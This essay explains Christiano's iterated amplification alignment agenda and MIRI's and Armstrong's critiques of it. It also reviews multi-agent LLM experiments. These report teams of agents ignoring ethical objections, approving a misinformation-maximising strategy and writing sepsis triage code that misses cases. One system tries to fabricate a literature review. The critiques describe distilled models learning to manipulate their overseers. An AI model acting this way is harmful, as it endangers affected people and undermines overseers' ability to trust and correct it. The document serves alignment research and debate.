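# MIRI's critiques of capability amplification, and whether they led to its decline

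## What capability amplification was meant to do

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), proposed capability amplification in October 2016. In this method, many copies of a weak but well-behaved agent work on a problem together, so that the group can do what no single copy could. Christiano wanted to train a new, faster model to reproduce the group's answers, build another group from copies of that model, and repeat the process for as long as it helped. He called this cycle iterated amplification, and others call it iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

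*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) reports that many people considered this the most complete agenda in AI safety. A summer research fellow wrote the overview in 2019, and it includes Christiano's comments on the draft. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the same problem for longer, doubted that the agenda could work. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained his reasons at length in 2018. By the end of 2021, Christiano had turned to another problem, getting a model to report what it knows. People disagree about how much MIRI's doubts contributed to this change.

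### Why human approval runs out

A machine learning system needs a score to learn from. In Go, the rules provide one by determining who wins. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for "be a good personal assistant", and a rule that is nearly right may be dangerous if the system is very good at finding whatever scores highest.

Before amplification, Christiano had proposed an "approval-directed agent", which takes the action that its human overseer would rate most highly if asked. The idea is attractive because an overseer would presumably not approve of being deceived or locked out of the controls, and a system does not need a deep theory of human values to work that out.

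Training on a person's judgment becomes a problem when the system is more capable than that person. Suppose it proposes a ten-thousand-page redesign of a national power grid. An engineer can say whether the summary looks sensible, so a system trained on her ratings will learn to write summaries that look sensible. Restricting the system to imitating her would be safer, but then it would be no better at grid design than she is. Christiano proposed to avoid this choice by changing who does the judging. In his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, he wrote that an unaided human would not understand what the AI was doing at all, so the overseer had to be a human together with a team of AIs. He added that approval might be too limiting a target on its own, but acceptable inside a process that keeps making the overseer more capable.

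Christiano's goal was narrower than the word "safe" suggests. He called an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that misjudges which shade of blue you wanted on the wall can still be aligned. Christiano said his agenda was meant to prevent intentional catastrophes, not mistaken ones. It also leaves out the social question of who ends up in charge of powerful AI. Alex Zhu explained in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that the agenda addresses only how to build arbitrarily powerful systems that stay under their operators' control.

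A corrigible agent stays under its operators' control. It helps them, keeps them informed and lets them correct it. An AI that correctly worked out your long-term values and pursued them with full force might well take power away from you next week, in order to grow faster and keep you safer. Christiano called such a system aligned but not corrigible. He preferred corrigible systems, partly because nobody could easily check whether the other kind had got the values right. He also thought that alignment should lead to corrigibility in practice, because an agent that is trying to do what its operator wants will try to be corrigible if the operator wants that.

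### One round of the loop

Christiano's own first example of amplification was a question about kitchen chemistry. Someone asks a question-answering system whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the system does not know. A person with access to the system can still get there. She asks it how one measures solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and the system together have answered a question that was beyond the system alone. That is amplification: using a weak policy, many times over and at whatever cost in time, to implement a better one. (A policy here is just a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does.)

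The amplified policy is slow. In Christiano's illustration, the weak policy runs in one second and the amplified one may take a day. Developers therefore add a second step, distillation, in which they train a single model to give the amplified policy's answers directly. The distilled model will usually be somewhat worse than the amplified policy but need far less computation to run.

Developers begin with a model that imitates a careful person at some task. They give a person many copies of this model, and she splits each hard question into easier ones, gives these to the copies and combines their answers. The developers then train a new model on the combined answers, or on her ratings of the new model's own attempts. The new model replaces the old one as her assistant, and the next round begins.

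A toy calculation shows why someone might expect this to produce large gains in capability. Suppose a person has one day to answer each question and can hand out ten sub-questions. If each of the ten people who receive these can hand out ten more, and each of the next hundred can do the same, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people, each working for one day. The model takes the place of everyone but the first person. If the current model's answer represents *W* person-days of labour, the next round's answer represents 1 + 10*W*, because the person works for one day and consults the model ten times. Starting from a model whose answers represent one person-day, three rounds reach the same 1,111 person-days, with only one person doing one day's work on each question in each round.

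| Stage | Who answers the ten sub-questions | Person-days behind each answer | The same if every distillation loses a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1 | a model of one person working alone | 11 | 9 |
| Round 2 | a model of the round 1 team | 111 | 73 |
| Round 3 | a model of the round 2 team | 1,111 | 585 |

A last distillation compresses the third team into one model, which gives its answer in a single step. The right-hand column allows for imperfect copying. The loop still works with a good deal of copying error, provided that each amplification gains more than the following distillation loses. Both columns count labour, which is a poor measure of ability. The 1,111 days add up to about three years, but nobody in the tree thinks about anything for longer than a day. Yudkowsky doubted, among other things, whether work split into such short pieces could still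 produce insight.

The argument that the outcome is aligned uses induction. The first model is aligned because it imitates a decent person in familiar situations. If amplification preserves alignment, the team is aligned too, and if distillation also preserves it, so is the next model. The same reasoning applies to each later round. Christiano knew that this was a sketch. In 2017 he noted that each agent might be well behaved only with high probability, and that the chance of error might grow exponentially along the chain of agents, in which case the argument would need repair. He also expected one of the two steps to contain almost all of the difficulty. He liked this division because each half looked easier than the whole problem.

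A third assumption is that some people, given assistants as bright as themselves and unlimited time and memory, could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve. Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to gather evidence on this assumption and on whether amplification preserves alignment.

### The limit of the process

If every distillation were perfect and computing power were unlimited, repeated amplification and distillation would lead to what Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is a person who answers questions with the help of copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. No machine can compute it, but it is useful to think with because it can be described very briefly in terms of one person's behaviour, and because anything HCH could not do is also out of reach for the real loop, however many rounds one runs.

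The term has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weak version, a copy gives one answer and disappears. In the strong version, the person can return to the same copy later, and copies can send one another references to other copies, so a message may refer to far more than anyone could read. The strong version can do more, but it is further from the idea of a person breaking a question into parts, since the person might keep questioning one clever copy and leave the thinking to it.

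Christiano used two concepts to study such limits. One policy is *reachable* from another if a chain of trainable policies connects them and each policy in the chain is no better than the amplification of the one before. An *obstruction* is a division of all policies into a lower and an upper set, such that amplifying a policy in the lower set never produces anything as good as a policy in the upper set. He planned to look for obstructions and then for amplification schemes that overcome them. In 2016 he thought amplification was less tractable than his other research problems and better suited to people with a philosophical bent than to engineers.

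### What Go had to do with it

A year later he had changed his mind, and he had a good illustration in a Go program. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had reached superhuman strength without studying any human games. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed out that the program has the same structure as his loop. It learns a prior, which predicts the move the program will choose, and a value function, which predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses both predictions to decide where to look. It then trains the prior to predict the move that the search selected. A better prior makes the next search stronger, which gives the prior better moves to learn from.

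In AlphaGo Zero, the search is the amplification and the training of the prior is the distillation. For ordinary tasks, Christiano wanted to keep this structure but replace the search with something like a person thinking longer with help. A standard reinforcement learner needs a reward that tracks what we care about, and nobody knows how to get one. A system built like AlphaGo Zero instead needs a way to improve a policy, and it repeats that step until the policy stops changing. If each improvement keeps the policy aligned, the final policy should be aligned too.

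The proposal depends on amplification preserving alignment, and Christiano did not base that condition on Go. He wrote that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would *not* preserve alignment. Commenters on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* also pointed out that every simulated game of Go ends with a winner, even if both sides play at random, which ties the program's evaluations to an external result. A person consulting models of herself has no such result to check against. Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero was in this sense better grounded, and more likely to be stable, than amplification in general. Yudkowsky would base an objection on the same difference. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a loop of this shape can produce great capability, but it is no evidence that the loop would preserve anyone's intentions.

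Still, by that October Christiano was calling alignment-preserving amplification a tractable problem that people could study immediately, either in machine learning or by organising groups of humans. In March 2017 he had given the basic strategy a "very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually training well-behaved, state-of-the-art model-free agents, which learn what to do directly, without planning through an explicit model of the world. He left out agents that do plan this way, which he expected to be a sticking point, so the estimate was not a forecast that amplification would solve alignment as a whole. His largest technical worry was robustness, meaning whether a model that behaved well in training could be kept from behaving badly in unfamiliar situations.

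### The price Christiano was willing to pay

The words "state-of-the-art" also make the estimate bolder than it looks. Christiano insisted that an aligned system be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as an unaligned system built with the same technology, because he thought somebody would otherwise build the unaligned one. He hoped people would use the method whenever they trained a system with deep learning, and that the resulting systems would look basically the same as the ones they would have trained anyway.

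He worked out roughly what that would take. Training would cost more because learning a reward and making the model robust slow it down, and because the amplified team has to oversee it. The cost of oversight is how often training consults the team, multiplied by how many times more the team costs to run than the model. He said he would be happy with a 10% slowdown and a team that costs a thousand times as much as the model, consulted once in every ten thousand runs. That adds 10% + 0.01% × 1,000, or 20%, to the cost of ordinary training. Ideally the fraction would shrink towards zero as the algorithms improved. In his 2018 replies to Yudkowsky on MIRI's website, he wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would leave the approach almost totally doomed.

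Some people who liked the idea doubted that it could meet this standard. One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* said amplification might be the most promising approach, then estimated how much longer OpenAI would need to build a general AI this way than to build one without regard for alignment. Defining the method narrowly, he gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. He concluded that the world would probably need regulation as well. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much of the disagreement about amplification was about the extra time it would take.

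### Christiano, MIRI and "messy" AI

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he came to run the team that worked on aligning language models. He then moved to the Alignment Research Center, where he was a researcher when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast. Amplification grew out of his earlier writing on approval-directed agents and on ALBA, an explicit design for a chain of ever more capable agents in which each trains its successor. ALBA already contained much of what Yudkowsky later criticised.

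MIRI's researchers had taken a different approach, studying the mathematics of idealised reasoners, which they called agent foundations. They worked on decision theory, including how to choose rationally when others can predict your choice, and on logical uncertainty, or how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical claim it has not had time to prove. They hoped to understand intelligence well enough to design an aligned AI on purpose.

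By early 2017 the two sides had been arguing for some time about whether this was necessary. They disagreed about whether anyone can align a "messy" AI, meaning one found by an automatic search for whatever scores well, such as gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks). Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, tried to write down each side's intuitions, which had much in common. Both sides thought that a highly intelligent system could have worthless goals, that such a system would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching individual failures would not help for long.

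MIRI concluded that training a neural network on a problem does not resolve our confusion about it. Training a network to guess whether theorems are true, for example, moves the problem of logical uncertainty into the network without solving it. And if we do not know why a system reasons as it does, MIRI argued, we have no good explanation for why it would be on our side.

Christiano thought that good reasoning might be as messy as biology. The success of deep learning suggested to him that the best systems would learn their rules of thought, regardless of what theorists preferred, and that the few safety researchers were unlikely to invent more than the rest of the field. He thought they should instead look for a way to turn any capability that others discovered into an equally powerful aligned one. If no such way existed, he expected the search to reveal a clear reason why, which would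 also be worth knowing. He also argued that amplification was formally the easier problem. MIRI had to break thinking down into steps that a transistor can carry out, while he needed only steps that a human can carry out, so a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his. Wei Dai, an independent critic of both camps, disagreed because a theory that tells an agent how to pursue its utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, is not much use to a person who doesn't have one.

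A disagreement about evolution lay behind this. Yudkowsky often pointed out that natural selection optimised human beings to spread their genes, yet produced creatures with hundreds of other goals and no explicit interest in that one. He expected gradient descent to go wrong in the same way. Christiano replied that nothing in evolution had been directed at preventing this, whereas engineers could test a system in situations where the intended goal and its rivals would lead to different behaviour, and could use a system nearly as intelligent to oversee the training. He thought making an AI corrigible was more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about something precise and complicated. This seems to be the central disagreement. Anyone who expects training to produce strange goals whatever the engineers do will see little point in the loop, since every distillation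 is another round of training.

Yudkowsky wrote up his case against amplification on 16 March 2018, and MIRI published it that May with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky described the rough memo as basically unedited and warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the proposal. He could not find any one set of assumptions under which the whole scheme worked, because each answer he got from Christiano seemed to make some other difficulty worse. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and said he agreed with much of the account, but he disagreed about what to do next. He thought most of these problems would also affect any design that came out of agent foundations, unless it avoided large-scale machine learning altogether, which he considered a very serious handicap. Working on decision theory in the meantime looked to him like procrastination. His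 description of the alternatives did not quite match MIRI's view. Its executive director, Nate Soares, reportedly expected an aligned AI, if one ever came, to combine ordinary machine learning for narrow tasks with parts of some other kind.

People who speak of MIRI's critique of amplification mostly mean Yudkowsky's. Soares, Rob Bensinger and others contributed to the argument over the years, but the institute had no single position. In May 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), written by a MIRI research fellow, listed iterated amplification among the "major contenders". The two sides never fully specified what they disagreed about, and the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of the disagreements as messy and not yet precise. The two sides were not hostile. Yudkowsky ended his 2018 memo by recommending that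 donors give Christiano as much money as he said he could use, and wished that Christiano knew how to use more.

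## Does a system built from aligned parts stay aligned?

Yudkowsky's first objection concerned the amplification step. He argued that even if every copy in the team is trying to help the person at the top, their combined work may not help her. He expected Christiano to agree, and asked what further assumption would justify expecting the combined work to help. He also gave a reason to expect trouble from large teams of short-lived assistants in particular.

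### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky began by claiming that an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands. A purchasing clerk who would never help a poisoner may still order the poison if her form shows only a catalogue number. In a very large team, he continued, perhaps no member can see which actions have which consequences, or why. The team may still act on that knowledge, because it can be spread across thousands of messages that nobody reads together. In that case the members' good intentions don't apply to the harm the team could do, and by default the team as a whole does not inherit them.

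Yudkowsky used John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to show how a whole can differ from its parts. Searle, a philosopher, imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in answer to the ones that come in. The answers are fluent, but the man understands none of them, and Searle concluded that a computer following such rules understands nothing either. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. A part's lack of understanding therefore need not carry over to the whole, and he saw no reason why alignment should carry over more reliably. The man's preferences also don't determine the room's. If somebody asks the room, in Chinese, what it would like from a restaurant, the order will not reflect the man's taste in food.

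The comparison came from a conversation in which Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe the amplified team as it would look before anyone trained a model to copy it. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass round the phone numbers of other agents, with no concept of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps fair. Yudkowsky argued that letting the workers depart from the rulebook would not help much, because a kind person who cannot follow the mathematics in the messages she handles cannot tell whether it serves a good purpose or a bad one.

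The objection has less force against a small tree of questions than against a vast bureaucracy. Someone who splits a question into ten knows why she asked each one, so every link in the tree has a person who understands it. But *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example in which that understanding is not enough. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes raising the number of views. Another group takes on that job without knowing why the views matter, and raises the number by counting every view three times, though neither group means the operator any harm.

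### "No problematic optimization"

Christiano answered that his argument was never that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He wrote that unalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" but the result of specific optimization pressures. Optimization means searching many possibilities for the one that scores best on some measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing any such optimization, and repeat.

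Ten assistants who each check one chapter of a report for errors are more capable together than one assistant, and no part of that process searches for ways to get around anyone. A team that drafts ten thousand reports and keeps the one its reviewers like best is also more capable, but it selects for whatever sways the reviewers, including flattery and well-hidden mistakes. Yudkowsky had raised an extreme version of this, a team so large that it amounts to a clever search for outputs its own members approve of, and he expected such a search to end up manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that if they do, "we're back to square one".

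Christiano's reply supplies the further assumption that Yudkowsky had asked for. If harmful optimization is the only source of misalignment, and neither the parts nor their arrangement contain any, then the whole is aligned. With that assumption the argument is not fallacious, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the arrangement contains no harmful optimization. The original objection still applies here, because a member who cannot see the whole cannot tell whether it is searching for something harmful. Christiano did not claim to have settled this. He planned to have a stronger overseer, with some insight into a weaker agent's thinking, catch harmful optimization. At the end of the exchange, he said his approach still faced several difficulties, including the need to better understand which forms of optimization cause trouble.

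A hostile commenter later accused him of wishing the pressure away, when even human employees work against their employers' interests. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he had never claimed to have done it. Human employees, he added, bring their whole evolutionary history to the job, which is a great deal of pressure to be misaligned. He then named three places where harmful optimization could enter a team of well-meaning copies:

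- The people in the system may optimize deliberately in order to stay competitive, and may be unable to align what they build.
- Some ideas may spread from copy to copy because they are good at spreading.
- Harmful planning may turn up now and then in the behaviour of the human whom the copies imitate.

He said he was struggling with these problems and believed there were plausible ways to deal with them. So he had reframed the question more than he had answered it, but people can work on the new version, because a designer can go through an arrangement step by step and check where it selects anything, and for what.

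### Majority votes and dangerous inputs

One of two techniques Christiano considered important for keeping a team aligned as it grows is reliability amplification, which combines agents that answer correctly only some of the time, say 80%, into a group that is almost always right. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest method is a majority vote. If the agents' errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, of eleven about 99%, and of twenty-one about 99.9%. But copies of one model are unlikely to err independently. A question that misleads one copy may mislead all twenty-one, in which case voting doesn't help.

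The FAQ gives the example of a weirdly compelling argument that could make a group of aligned agents "go insane", so that they behave unpredictably or start working against the operator. Security amplification aims to build a group that fewer such inputs can break. One way is to show each member only a small piece of any message, too short to carry a persuasive argument. But members who see less also understand less, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that they already understood too little.

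Neither technique would catch the YouTube mistake. The second group had a clear assignment and nobody was attacking it, and a vote among its members might well have confirmed that triple-counting raises the number of views. The FAQ, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his position, calls it an open question how to preserve alignment robustly through amplification. One open problem it lists, which is close to Yudkowsky's own picture, is whether people can safely break down every task we care about without, in effect, building an aligned AI out of "human transistors".

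### Armstrong's ministers and ghosts

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published his criticisms in 2018 as *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. He had no major objection to distillation, but he thought that "preserving alignment" was not a valid concept. He argued that an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. A new model may behave as well as its predecessor when it has the same tasks and the same policies to choose among. But its developers want to give it harder tasks and more options, and its earlier good behavior doesn't establish that it will behave well under those conditions.

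Armstrong also makes a point similar to Yudkowsky's. He imagines an agent driving a virtuous person to an important meeting when it comes upon a pigeon in the road. Whether the agent may run over the pigeon depends on whether the bird is one of far too many in the city or the last male passenger pigeon. A sub-agent therefore needs either the full context, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work, or instructions that cover every trade-off, which Armstrong thought would be as hard to write as the whole of human values. Christiano's narrow definition of alignment partly answers this objection, because an agent that kills the last male passenger pigeon out of ignorance may still be trying to help.

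Armstrong also compared the human at the top to a king with all-seeing ministers. The human depends on the copies to summarise information and predict the results of her decisions, so they can push her towards any decision without telling her anything false. They can do this without conspiring, as long as they share a bias and are able to influence her.

His most telling examples, though, are the "ghosts", goals that arise during the process without anyone putting them there. If the human runs many copies, each with a different random seed, and stops as soon as one produces a plan she likes, distillation trains the next model to produce plans she likes as quickly as possible. After a few more rounds, Armstrong expected, the models would be extremely good at manipulating her. Screening them for corruption has the same weakness, because it rewards models that *look* uncorrupted. A well-meaning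 person might even create a ghost on purpose, by telling her copies to manipulate later overseers whose judgment she distrusts.

These examples seriously challenge Christiano's reply. Any busy manager might stop at the first good plan, and doing so already selects for whatever pleases her. Armstrong thought both kinds of ghost would be easy to patch, but he worried that patching the problems people find gives little evidence about the ones they have missed.

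In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that each model is supposed to learn corrigibility, which may tolerate errors better than a full set of values would, though he allowed that this could be an illusion. Another commenter, who had been working with Ought for a few months, agreed that nothing in the scheme guarantees alignment. He liked that it divides work into tasks a person can read, so investigators could trace a failure to particular questions, but he admitted that tracing gets messy once a model has distilled them.

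### What groups of language models do

If several hundred AI agents in a security test worked together to attack an outside company, that would be weak evidence that aligned parts can form a misaligned system, unless someone had first checked that each agent behaved well alone.

Controlled comparisons are more useful. The experiments below test whether a group of well-behaved members is itself well behaved. They don't run Christiano's loop, because they include no distillation and the members are ordinary language models rather than imitations of a careful person.

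A group of models can settle on a choice that its members did not prefer at the start. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. The agents remember recent rounds. Nearly every group reached a common convention, although no rule told the agents to, and it was often not the one they had initially preferred. A single copy of Meta's Llama model leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more reversed the preference. When the words were "her" and "his", groups built from two of the four models tested settled on one word and groups built from the other two settled on the other, although the single models had almost identical leanings.

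De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a formula for this kind of behaviour. They took groups of 50 agents, repeatedly picked one, told it what the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. Let *m* be the number of agents for the first opinion minus the number for the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then close to

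P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1],

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and *h* its own leaning. Take β = 2 and *h* = 0.2 as an illustration. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the opinion it favours 69% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents hold the other opinion, it picks its favourite only 8% of the time, so the group stays where it is, against the leaning of every member.

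De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opinions and found many combinations in which a group could get stuck like this, including about 60% of the pairs for Google's Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. In one test they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept the opinion those agents had brought. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, a group running the same model went back to renewables even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

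They use "misalignment" to mean an opinion contrary to the group's own leaning, not a harmful act. Still, no part of these groups performs a search, so their results are some evidence against the idea that only optimization pressure can turn a group against its members' inclinations. Christiano can easily answer this case, because in a plain tree of questions no one needs to be told what the majority thinks. Agents that can message one another freely would be more exposed to this problem.

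*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) also reports that changing the order in which agents speak can change the outcome dramatically, even if all are instructed to follow the same standards. In the 1,584 group simulations of *Alignment Backfire* (2026), adding more members instructed to behave well made English-speaking groups healthier but Japanese-speaking groups worse. The Japanese result appeared in only one of the three models, so it may be specific to that model.

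Teams of agents working on a task are closer to the YouTube example. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams. In ten of the tasks, the agents had to write a consultant's proposal for a scenario modelled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the real case, a lender had allegedly increased its profits through discriminatory lending. A grading model scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave.

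With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, while teams did better on the business goals. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams agreed, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

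The transcripts show how the teams came to overlook ethical problems. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, worked on the proposal without considering its ethics. Agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one of the software tasks, which involved a news recommender, the agent writing the evaluation script proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent in charge of ranking had built a more balanced method, but approved the strategy when asked.

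Better training of the individual model may help. When Shen and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, measured on the 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on a medical task. On the news recommender it stayed at 0.142. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team.

Later results ended the hope that newer models would close the gap. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the software tasks with teams of one manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the paper compared five models. In the medical task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked them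 to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95% target, costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught by a team's program, compared with a single agent's (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
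| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

The pattern was different on the news recommender, where Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The others' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. A developer can therefore predict little about how a team of a model's copies will behave on one task from how the model behaves alone or how the team behaves on another task.

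Much of the sepsis gap depended on whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record these three behaviours. Once they controlled for them, the single agent's average advantage over the team shrank from 24 points to 4. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents that would have dealt with a problem when working alone left it to others when working in a team. For the news recommender, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

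Yudkowsky and Christiano could both cite these results as support. The results confirm that a team of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned, which neither man had disputed. They also fit Christiano's diagnosis, since the instructions pressured both the teams and the single agents to cut costs, and the single agents resisted better.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent, except that Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the recommender. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) goes further and argues that a good structure can get reliable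 behaviour from unreliable members by controlling which agent sees what. When one such system was given an impossible literature review, it first tried to make things up, but after five rounds it was moving towards refusing and proposing alternatives.

This supports Christiano's hope that a good arrangement can do what good members alone cannot. But the safety lead could help because one coder was able to run the whole program and see that it would send sick patients home. A single agent could even have written the program alone. Christiano wanted amplification for work that is beyond any single member, and a team doing such work may have nobody who can check the whole result in this way.

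## Can many limited thinkers solve what none of them understands?

Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if every team stays perfectly loyal. He doubted that a large group of modest thinkers, each working briefly on a fragment, would ever have the ideas that one very capable mind could. Christiano had challenged him to name a bottleneck that an amplified team could not get past. Yudkowsky found this hard, partly because he was not sure he understood the system, and partly because the clearest example would be a task for which nobody had a crisp algorithm. He chose the invention of a technique for training neural networks.

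### The Hessian-free example

Knowing how the slope of a neural network's error changes in every direction helps in adjusting the network well. The table of those changes, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization can use this information without writing out the table, because calculating the table's effect on any one direction takes about as much computation as calculating the slope.

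Yudkowsky imagined many copies of an agent that is smart but has learned little mathematics. Each copy runs for at most one day in total, which is long enough to get from arithmetic to algebra. He asked how a system of such agents could ever invent Hessian-free optimization. He admitted that nobody used the method any more, but he chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. Anyone who has felt a car speed up has some intuition for second derivatives, but no such experience would let a person without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. He thought that even if a good metaphor existed, someone who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

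When Yudkowsky posed his question, he excluded one easy answer, which is that clerks following simple rules can carry out any computation, given enough clerks and paper, and so could run a program that does the inventing. Agents working in this way, he wrote, would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. The inventing would then be done by an AI that no member of the group understands, and the members' good intentions would not constrain it. He claimed only that the group could not produce the result by understanding it, and Christiano needed the understanding as well as the result.

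The answer depends a lot on how long each simulated person can run. Yudkowsky understood the limit to be one day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a month. He also understood that the first agents would be less intelligent than an average person, and he put their IQ at 90. He was not sure that a system of such people, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel, but he believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things.

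Perhaps each agent could leave good notes so that the next one learns faster, just as a textbook can teach a mathematician calculus in a few months. But the reading has to fit into the same day as the work. If catching up takes six hours out of eight, only two remain for anything new, and every discovery lengthens the reading unless some agents spend whole days shortening it. The agents could also specialise, with one learning about slopes and another about large tables of numbers. But the invention would then depend on a connection between two subjects, and no agent has time to learn both.

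### Why a Go program does not settle it

Yudkowsky did not dispute that a loop of this kind works for AlphaGo Zero, the program Christiano had taken as his model. But he credited its tree search, which finds better moves when it runs longer and explores more widely. Training the network on the search's results lets it approximate a much longer search with less computation. The final test is a formal measure of winning, which does not depend on the network's assessment of its own play.

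Yudkowsky contrasted this with a different Go player, a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself and can run for as many rounds as one likes. Suppose its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive amplifier trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 rounds, runs the original for another 200 rounds from there, and trains again. Yudkowsky supposed that the original network does not keep improving forever. In that case, the procedure only helps it reach sooner the moves it would eventually have settled on, and nothing in the setup checks whether those moves win games. He concluded that amplification works only to the extent that the thing being amplified is already capable of being very smart in the limit.

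Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he thought humans, even those with only a short time, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face.

One could easily accept that a careful person with ten thousand years would work out most of what we need to know, and still doubt that ten thousand years' worth of separate days would achieve the same thing. Both approaches split the problem into parts, but the long-lived thinker carries what she has learned from one part to the next. One sceptic compared a mind to a meeting at which people mostly sit and listen, but speak up when somebody suggests an idea they tried last week without success. In a tree of short-lived workers, each one reports and leaves, so nobody is there to say that the idea has already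 failed. A manager would have to think of asking whether anyone had tried it.

Christiano thought the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment". The Hessian-free example itself was out of reach, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought they could do things that seemed even harder to him, but he did not know what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He first wanted Yudkowsky to state more precisely what he expected to fail, and hoped they could find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed. They named no such task in their published exchange, so the experiments that followed are only indirect evidence.

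### Learning from the pieces alone

The first of them, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), appeared seven months after Yudkowsky wrote his memo. It trained a network on five puzzles without ever showing it a correct answer to a full question. In one puzzle, 64 items are shuffled the same way several times, and the task is to find where a given item ends up. A helper can look up where one shuffle sends any item. To find an item's position after five shuffles, the helper asks the network where the item will be after two, asks where an item in that position goes after two more, and looks up the last shuffle.

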